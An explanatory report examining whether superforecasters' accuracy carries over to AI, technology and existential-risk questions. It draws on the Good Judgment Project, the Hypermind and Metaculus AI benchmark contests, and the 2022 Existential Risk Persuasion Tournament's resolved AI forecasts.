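# Does superforecasting skill carry over to technology, AI and existential-risk questions?

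## What superforecasting skill is and how its transfer can be tested

A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, most of them about world politics. Participants put probabilities on events that will soon happen or not, such as a president's departure before a given date, and the organisers score every answer once the outcome is known. The label comes from a competition that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Researchers have since asked superforecasters very different questions, including how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve and how likely humanity is to die out. They did not earn the label for accuracy on those subjects. The skill *transfers* if their advantage carries over to kinds of question other than those on which they earned it. Whether it does depends a good deal on whom or what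 we compare them with.

### The tournament and the label

The competition grew out of doubts about expert judgment. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions he had collected from 284 experts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), these experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the competition to a later National Academy of Sciences report, which urged systematic tracking of intelligence analysts' forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, responded by holding the competition among five university teams. All the teams faced the same questions, but each recruited its own volunteers and devised its own way of pooling their answers.

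The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won by a wide margin every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that it gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project first selected its best forecasters. The opening season began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. When it ended, the project took the top five performers from each of its twelve experimental groups, 60 people or roughly the top 2%, and put them in five elite teams for the following season. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project selected people on a single measure, their accuracy ranking at the end of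 a season that lasted about nine months and usually had more than 100 questions.

People could later also become superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor, which recruits from the most accurate users of its public website, Good Judgment Open. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), include both routes in their definition and add that most superforecasters came by the older one. The newer route doesn't select on accuracy alone, since Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists good comments and collegiality alongside "elite accuracy". Papers on AI forecasting often use the word even more loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "superforecaster-level" for the pooled forecast of a group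 of skilled people, which is harder to match than the forecasts of a typical member.

### How forecasts are scored

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The IARPA tournament used an older version that adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". This doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and answering 50% to everything scores 0.5.

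The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and falls without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. With the single-gap Brier score and natural logarithms, they score as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
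|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

If the event happens, the Brier scores of the 1% and 10% forecasts are fairly close, but the log score of the 1% forecast is twice as bad. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

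The choice of scoring rule rarely matters for questions whose probabilities are near the middle of the scale, and Mellers and colleagues found that their main results held under both rules. The choice matters more for rare events, where both rules are slow to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Over a long run of such questions, the 10% forecaster gets the better Brier score only if the events happen more than 5.5% of the time, and the better log score only if they happen more than about 4% of the time. It takes dozens of resolved questions (questions settled under rules fixed beforehand) to tell whether the events happen more often than that.

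Raw scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare. In an example from the same paper, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. If superforecasters score worse on AI than on elections, they may have lost their advantage over other forecasters, or the AI questions may be harder. The only way to tell is to compare their forecasts with other forecasts of the same events made at about the same time.

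### The original questions and the lasting advantage

The tournament's questions were mostly political and economic, such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The first two seasons had 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Many were about whether some change would happen before a deadline, so "no change" was a natural starting answer, and one of the project's training modules included a warning against predicting too much change.

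A question from 2011 shows how the method works and where it falls short. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of December. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was the base rate, or how often such an event had happened in the reference class of past four-month periods. They lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. The trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the untrained volunteers who worked alone.

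The approach worked over many questions. On the same scale, the new superforecaster teams of the second season averaged 0.25 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.07 for those made in its last. Ordinary teams with the same training in probability averaged 0.40 and 0.16. Experts the project consulted beforehand disagreed about whether the superforecasters would fall back toward the average, as people do when their top results came from luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two consecutive years.

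Individuals performed less consistently than the group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. A correlation of that size implies some regression toward the mean, so teamwork probably helped the elite teams maintain their full lead. Hard work also helped. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question in the second season, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

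The evidence for the years after 2015 comes mainly from Good Judgment Inc., the company that sells the forecasts. Its white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) took 108 questions that the firm had posted both to its superforecasters and on its public site over six years, and compared only forecasts of the same question made on the same day. The superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public users 0.259, again on the 0-to-2 scale. When each group's forecasts were pooled, the gap narrowed to 0.146 against 0.195. Same-day matching removes the advantage of forecasting later with more news, but it doesn't control for effort, which again differed greatly between the groups. Each superforecaster made almost 11 forecasts per question, and each public user fewer than three. Still, a gap of that size over six years is unlikely to be luck. The result shows that the skill lasts, but the subjects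 were much the same as before (elections, economics and policy, with COVID-19 added), so it doesn't show how well the skill carries over to other subjects.

Mellers and colleagues studied 743 participants and found that the best forecasters reasoned better from patterns, thought more flexibly, deliberated longer and revised their forecasts more often. None of these traits is specific to politics, so they may help on other subjects. The best forecasters also knew more about politics, which has no obvious use on a question about computer chips. AI Impacts cites further evidence for a general skill. People who did well on one region of the world, or at one question length, tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. But all the questions came from one tournament about world affairs, and AI Impacts warns that the evidence may not extend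 to technology or to distant events.

### Three claims under one word

"The skill transfers to AI" can mean that superforecasters beat the general public on AI questions, that they beat AI experts, or that they beat a simple mechanical rule. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The easiest thing to test is whether superforecasters beat the public. This requires a new set of questions, enough of which resolve, and a sample of ordinary people who answer at the same time. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests AI systems' forecasting and includes human comparison groups, follows the usual design. It gave 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters 20 random questions each from the same set of 200, then scored each group's median answer. The public had a one-hour survey and the superforecasters had nine days, so any gap between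 the medians reflects time spent as well as skill. The comparison is still useful for deciding whose forecast to use, but it makes it hard to tell what the skill is.

To show that superforecasters beat domain experts, a study must choose its experts for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Atanasov and Himmelstein insist on distinguishing experts, who can be identified by their résumés, from skilled forecasters, who can be identified only by scored predictions. The questions must also fall within the experts' field, since a machine-learning researcher, for example, has no special knowledge of oil prices. Finally, the study must combine both groups' forecasts in the same way. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes how the Good Judgment Project's own aggregate gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result toward 0 or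 1. If an aggregate like that beats a plain average of experts' forecasts, the method of aggregation may explain as much of the difference as the forecasters' skill does.

Researchers can test whether superforecasters beat mechanical rules without a second group of people, because the rules need only the figures available on the day of the forecast. Studies can omit this test more easily than the others. Beating experts does not show that superforecasters would beat the rules, because the experts may do worse than the rules too, as those in Tetlock's 2005 study often did.

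### Two mechanical forecasts

A *no-change forecast* predicts that the latest value of a quantity, or the present state of affairs, will persist. *Trend extrapolation* predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. If *x* is last year's value and *y* is this year's, the no-change forecast for *h* years ahead is *y*. A straight-line trend gives *y* + *h*(*y* − *x*), and constant percentage growth gives *y*(*y*/*x*)ʰ.

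Suppose the best AI system scores 40% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), up from 20% a year earlier. For next year, a no-change forecast gives 40%, a straight-line trend gives 60%, and a constant-growth trend gives 80%. Say the median forecast is 42% among the public, 50% among experts and 55% among superforecasters, and the true score turns out to be 75%. The superforecasters were more accurate than the public, the experts and the no-change forecast, but less accurate than both trend forecasts. A study that compared them only with other people would report that they did best. If the score had reached only 45%, the public would have been closest and the trend forecasts furthest off.

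The example also shows that "trend" can mean either a straight line or a growth curve. A researcher who picks between them after seeing the outcome can make almost any human forecaster look good or bad, so researchers need to choose the rule beforehand. On yes-or-no questions, a literal no-change forecast gives 0% to anything that has not happened yet, so a single surprise results in an infinitely bad log score. A fair version allows for error, for instance by using how much the quantity has varied in the past.

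The project trained superforecasters in both rules, telling them to look for comparable past cases and to extrapolate when a quantity varied continuously. It is still uncertain which rule they tend to use on an unfamiliar subject.

### How technology and extinction questions differ

Many technology questions are about how much a quantity will change, such as a test score, a price or the number of plants in operation. Assuming no change is usually a reasonable default when forecasting whether a government will stay in office, but it is a poor one for these quantities, and base rates from slower periods can mislead when growth is fast. The outcomes also tend to be correlated. If AI advances faster than expected, a dozen benchmark questions may all resolve on the high side, so a single misjudgment about the pace of progress can count as twelve errors. A tournament that mixes questions about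 Zimbabwean politics and oil prices provides more nearly independent tests.

Higher-stakes events have fewer precedents. Mellers and colleagues argue that people can forecast even unique events with some accuracy, and the tournament's results support this for events with similar precedents. One of their examples, Greece leaving the eurozone, would have been a first, but governments had abandoned currency arrangements before. Human extinction has never happened, and the nearest substitutes, such as the extinctions of other species or the worst past pandemics, suggest very different probabilities. The probabilities of high-stakes events are also often small. According to a blog post accompanying the AI Impacts page, reasonable answers to the tournament's questions lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters who can tell 30% from 60% may not be able to tell 1% from 0.01%.

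Long-range questions also give forecasters less feedback than the tournament did. Mellers and colleagues counted the tournament's long wait for answers among the conditions that usually make for poor judgment, though that wait was only a matter of months. Forecasters could see their Brier scores on a leaderboard and learn from them. They can't learn from their scores on questions about 2050 in time for it to be useful, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Tetlock, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes from his book, sees no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitical or economic events ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by the fifth year. To get around the delay, Murphy and colleagues suggest finding out who is most accurate on questions that resolve soon, then looking at those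 people's forecasts on distant ones. That helps only if people who are accurate about next year also tend to be accurate about the middle of the century.

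## Crowd forecasts of machine-learning benchmarks, 2019 to 2023

The view that skilled forecasters underestimate AI progress comes in large part from two competitions. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned one in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the other in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Both asked how high AI systems would score on benchmarks by a given date. The Hypermind results came out first, in July 2022, and the errors were much larger than in the Metaculus competition.

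### The Hypermind forecasts for June 2022

In August and September 2021, forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of free-response problems from high-school mathematics contests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can identify the object in a small image slightly altered to mislead it.

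| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Forecasters gave a full range of probabilities as well as a best guess. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, whereas well-calibrated intervals would miss about one result in ten. The other two results fell inside the intervals, but toward the edges. Progress was slower than forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness to attack. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2023), the crowd had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH.

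The size of the MATH error depends partly on luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The crowd's forecasts for later years are better evidence that it underestimated progress, because they don't depend on a single day. The crowd expected 21% on MATH in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early, and the record was 69.6% by June 2023. In 2025 the best systems scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

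Even so, the crowd's forecasts were closer to the results than no-change forecasts on both MATH and MMLU. A no-change forecast for MATH would have been 6.9%. Forecasters could hardly extrapolate a trend for MATH, because the benchmark had appeared only in January 2021. According to Planned Obsolescence, its creators had also warned that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Forecasters who read the MATH paper therefore had good reason to be cautious.

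Steinhardt, whose research group had built MATH, thought at the time that the crowd was too optimistic and found its forecast of more than 50% by 2025 hard to believe. After the 2022 results, he argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off than the crowd. He had no recorded forecasts to check this against, and his evidence is too weak to show that the crowd beat the experts. It consisted of his own surprise, his impression that he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and a remark from someone who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

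### Was it the platform or the forecasters?

Several participants blamed Hypermind's website, which capped how wide a forecast could be. A forecaster who suspected that MATH scores might jump to 50% could not always express that. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), remembered the cap as a severe constraint on some questions and suspected that the site's charts of current scores pulled poorly informed forecasters toward low numbers.

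The cap probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions, gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the site had let him widen it. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile, the value he gave a 5% chance of being exceeded. Pay may also have been a problem. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years, which Steinhardt estimated came to about $20 per person for each question.

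Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast that avoided most of these problems. The team predicted the best MATH score in 2026, using software without a cap. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt didn't ask the team about 2022, so this doesn't count as a missed forecast, but it suggests that better pay and software would not have been enough to fix the problem.

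Not all of these forecasters were certified superforecasters, which is a more serious objection for the question of transfer. Planned Obsolescence calls the Hypermind participants "superforecasters", and Steinhardt sometimes does too, but he uses the word to mean a generalist with a strong track record. Hypermind recruited its own forecasters, and the contest didn't require Good Judgment's credential. Lifland, whom Steinhardt had described as a superforecaster, replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense.

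### The follow-up in June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group working out forecasts for the following June, then published his own. His medians were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. The results, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, were 69.6% and 86.4%, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Both were well within the range he expected, but two questions are far too few to establish that someone is well calibrated.

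Steinhardt judged that the public users of Metaculus did slightly better than he did. He had seen the Metaculus forecast for MATH and raised his own median from 71% toward it, so the two forecasts were not independent. Still, a public crowd predicted results on these benchmarks about as well as a specialist whose group had helped create them.

Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own forecasts, though he had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. They had another month to revise, but the result still fell far outside their range. They did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result.

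Steinhardt also took an early look at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which FRI had superforecasters and domain experts make and debate forecasts between June and October 2022. The XPT participants were the only group in his comparison that FRI had divided into superforecasters and experts. Their forecasts were for benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, so he could not score them against the 2023 results. Instead, he used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a substitute for the outcome.

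The method works as follows. If a group's forecast is sound, the result should exceed its 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Steinhardt calculated how likely that was according to the newer Metaculus forecast:

| XPT group | Chance that MATH exceeds the group's 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU does |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |
| AI experts | about 15% | about 30% |

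By this measure, both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the measure compares their forecasts with another forecast, made by Metaculus users who had an extra year of news and could also have been wrong about 2024. The actual results for that year are a much better test.

In the XPT's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. Their first forecasts were due at about the time Google published Minerva's result, and Steinhardt acknowledged that the experts may have heard about it sooner. If so, part of the experts' advantage came from following the field, which a generalist can also do with enough time.

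Overall, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. This reversed his view of a year earlier that experts would do worse than generalists. He suggested that experts who agree to register forecasts are more likely to be good at forecasting, and that they may think harder about a formal forecast than about a remark in a hallway, the kind of expert opinion he had relied on in 2022.

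### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The competition that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 included questions on computing hardware, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, as well as benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts came from an algorithm that pools users' predictions much as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did.

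Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the forecast's probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. For all 69 questions together, the spread was roughly even, and a statistical test found no sign of bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and publication counts, and these errors offset each other in the overall result. Forecasters also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but this could easily be chance.

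Of the 32 benchmark questions, 15 had results in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, compared with about eight expected from unbiased forecasts. The errors were small compared with those on MATH: none of the 15 results was more than about five and a half points from the median forecast, and many fell in the top quarter mainly because the forecasts were so narrow. One question was about the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of detecting objects in images. Half of the forecast's probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the existing record. A new paper appeared about a month after the question closed, and the answer was 58.7.

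The 32 questions also covered only 13 benchmarks, most of them at two or three dates, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent questions would. The crowd did not underestimate every benchmark. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the top score stayed at 90.94 from June 2021 to February 2023, while the crowd had forecast 91.85 for the later date.

The largest overestimates had several causes. For January 2022, the crowd expected the best graphics processor to deliver about three times as much performance per dollar as it did. Prieto attributes this to a temporary rise in prices caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The crowd also expected researchers to post about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing over a year, but they posted about 8,100. Prieto thinks forecasters had assumed exponential growth would continue. A general preference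 for "no change" can't explain all the crowd's errors, because it expected almost no movement on COCO but too much growth in papers.

Some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, the tournament asked about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which Prieto notes are mostly used for simulations and often unsuited to training AI. Paper counts over a few months can depend on conference deadlines. So the overestimates don't cancel out the underestimates on benchmarks, and they don't show that forecasters expected too much of AI systems themselves.

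In the discussion under the post, Prieto said he was 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He was less sure that it would continue to, since forecasters could learn from the experience. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, from July 2021, had found weak signs that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. So when the MATH result arrived a year later, the record did not yet suggest that crowds generally underestimated AI progress.

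### How much the log scores show

Prieto also compared the tournament with all Metaculus questions that asked for a number or a date. The average log score when each question closed was 0.701 in the tournament and 2.17 across all such questions. Unlike the log score described earlier, this one is zero when a forecast is no better than spreading probability evenly over the range the question allowed, and higher is better. With base-2 logarithms, an average of 0.701 corresponds to putting about 1.6 times as much probability near the true answer as an even spread would, and 2.17 to about 4.5 times as much.

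The tournament forecasts therefore contained some information, but less than usual for the site. This does not establish that the crowd was worse at forecasting AI, because the score depends on the range of answers the question allows. Suppose everyone knows that a benchmark score will fall between 80 and 90. A forecast spread evenly over those ten points scores 3.3 if the question allows any answer from 0 to 100, but zero if it allows only 80 to 90.

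Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus pointed out in the same discussion that timing also makes the comparison unfair. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site. Prieto had found no link within the tournament between the length of this wait and the score, but the waits ranged from about four months to two years, so the finding is weak evidence about questions that close only days before the answer is known.

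Prieto's finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread is also weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because even a perfect forecast sometimes does worse than an even spread. Mühlbacher gave the example of rolling two dice. A perfect forecast of the total gives more probability than an even spread only to totals from 5 to 9, so it beats the even spread on just two-thirds of rolls.

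An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with forecasters drawn from the site's top performers and AI safety experts, had an average of 1.766 and showed no sign of bias. This is at most weak evidence in favour of specialists, because the average covers only 11 questions and they were not the same ones.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, 2023), a broader analysis by Metaculus staff, avoids part of the timing problem by scoring forecasts over the whole period a question was open. It covers all 152 AI questions that had resolved on the site. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the median of users' recent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. On the other 88, the crowd scored 0.096 on a measure that averages Brier scores over every possible cut-off, against 0.172 for an even spread. The company was evaluating its own platform, but these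 margins are large enough to reject the idea that the crowd was close to guessing. They don't show whether the crowd would have beaten trend extrapolation, which is much harder to beat than an even spread.

### What the two competitions say about transfer

Both competitions tested the broad idea that people who are good at forecasting in general will also be good at forecasting AI. Neither tested certified superforecasters as a group, since Metaculus is open to anyone and Hypermind's crowd was a mixture of people whose full records have not been published. Some of the Metaculus results support the idea. Mühlbacher and colleagues found that the site's weighted forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182 on yes-or-no AI questions, better than the plain median's 0.207. On questions about numbers and dates it did slightly worse, scoring 0.103 against 0.096. The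 weighted forecast also pushes probabilities toward the extremes, so neither difference measures the value of a good record alone.

Lifland's results suggest that the form of the question matters as well as its subject. *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* (Lifland, 2022) describes a strong general record, including first place on the forecasting platform INFER and a better Brier score than the typical user on Good Judgment Open (0.23 against 0.301). He came 70th of 146 in the first year of the Hypermind contest and 15th in the Metaculus tournament, which he thought mostly tested how well forecasters could extrapolate a trend and put a suitable range around it. His extreme forecasts on yes-or-no questions were nearly all right, but his ranges for numerical questions were too narrow. The geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters gave much less practice at setting such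 ranges.

In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users and Hypermind forecasters, both groups of generalists, predicted the MMLU score for the same date, but their medians were roughly ten points apart. That gap is as large as the error that made the first MMLU forecast look so poor. This is another reason to treat the Hypermind result on its own as weak evidence about how certified superforecasters would have done.

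## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: the resolved AI questions

Unlike the Metaculus and Hypermind competitions, the XPT separated certified superforecasters from AI experts, so the two groups could be compared. In 2022, FRI asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as nearer-term developments in the same fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters had given the actual AI outcomes much lower probabilities than the domain experts had. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

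### How the tournament worked

A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for distant ones. The XPT therefore mixed short-run and long-run questions and rewarded good arguments as well as good forecasts. FRI wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on the short-run questions was associated with any particular view of the long-run ones.

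About half of the participants were superforecasters and half were experts. Published accounts give 80 for one group and 89 for the other but disagree on which was larger. The difference is too small to affect the results. The experts typically worked in university departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts.

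The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Forecasts closed on 31 October, after the fourth stage. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so the complaint that forecasters in the Hypermind contest had little reason to try applies less to the XPT.

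FRI counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives 59, apparently because some questions covered several dates, such as the best MATH score in 2024 and again in 2030. FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions, so the forecasts on any one question may come from far fewer than 169 people. Very few AI experts answered some of the AI questions, so *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which covers the forecasts of computing and spending, pools experts of all kinds.

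For long-run questions, FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses whether incentives may still have biased the answers. Superforecasters might have given low numbers because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and experts might have been protecting their reputations. The first worry hardly applies to the resolved AI questions, because anyone can check a benchmark score from 2024.

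After the results came out, a few participants also complained online that FRI had not been strict about whom it counted as a superforecaster, and one believed that FRI had put them in that group by mistake. These are only anecdotes, but mislabelled participants would make the superforecasters look more like ordinary forecasters than they are.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who worry about AI may also expect it to improve quickly, which would help them on these questions whether or not they knew more. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made unusually extreme forecasts about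 the long run but not about the short run, which counts against this explanation.

### What each group expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its 2025 accuracy report, gives each group's probabilities for four AI results. Three are the best scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. Steinhardt's forecasters had also predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

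| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For the three benchmarks, the figure is presumably the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a chance close to zero. If so, the benchmark forecasts were better than they look, because someone whose median was exactly right would have given the result only 50%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY means their forecast was nearly right, and the MATH and MMLU scores were near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. Even the superforecasters' figures for MATH and MMLU are above 5%, so those scores would fall just inside a 90% interval.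 The 2022 results on the same two benchmarks had fallen outside the Hypermind crowd's intervals.

The Olympiad forecasts were much worse. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold in 2035 and the median domain expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The experts did better, but they had given a gold by 2025 only an 8.6% chance.

The actual scores support Steinhardt's early finding, based on a later Metaculus forecast, that both groups' forecasts were too low and the superforecasters' were lower. But the superforecasters missed by slightly less than Metaculus had expected. Metaculus users had given the MMLU score an even chance of passing the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and judging by the 7.2%, it fell just short.

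The experts also underestimated progress on MATH. Their median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast of 80.7%. According to a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code had reached 84.3% by August 2023. That result didn't count under the rules Steinhardt was using, which excluded calculators, but it shows that systems with ordinary tools passed the forecast level a year or more before the experts expected.

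### Why the experts were closer

The gap in the first round arose partly because the superforecasters didn't anticipate Minerva. By the final round they had raised their forecasts a good deal. In a written argument, at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's first contest, where the forecasts had been too low, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts were still too low, so either few forecasters took the warning seriously or they didn't adjust far enough.

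Published results seem to have moved the superforecasters more than argument did. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, had little effect on either side's views of the threats to humanity. This finding mainly concerns longer-run questions, where no new result like Minerva's could settle a dispute.

Some forecasters may also have had private information. A participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest, commenting on Steinhardt's post, recalled skipping the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Others with similar access may have answered it. If so, some of the gap reflects information that superforecasters could not have found however much they read. However, a handful of insiders probably wouldn't change a group's typical forecast much, and it is unlikely that anyone in 2022 had inside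 knowledge of the 2025 Olympiad.

The four results don't show which of several explanations is correct. The experts may have understood AI progress better, they may have followed the news more closely, or FRI may have recruited unusually optimistic ones. Only the first would give the experts a lasting advantage that a diligent generalist would find hard to copy.

### How much the four results count

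The *likelihood ratio* in the last column of the table is the experts' probability for the result divided by the superforecasters'. It measures how strongly the result favours the experts. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI should move to odds of 2.3 to 1 in the experts' favour on the MATH result alone. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) to give odds of about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive.

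But if the four questions were independent, even the experts, who did better, would have given the combined results only about a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. It is much more likely that one development, the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models, caused most or all of the results. Two of the four tests consist of contest mathematics, and versions of a single model, GPT-4, set the mid-2023 records on both MATH and MMLU.

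A simple model shows how much difference a shared cause makes. Suppose both groups think each of the four results has an 80% chance of happening if AI goes through a surge and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the experts give the surge a 30% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. The experts then give each result a probability of 25.4% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02), and the superforecasters 9.8%. These are close to the real averages.

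In the model, the chance that all four results happen together is 12.3% according to the experts and 4.1% according to the superforecasters. The results therefore favour the experts by 3 to 1, the same as the ratio between the two groups' probabilities for a surge. Multiplying the four ratios as though the questions were independent would wrongly give about 45 to 1.

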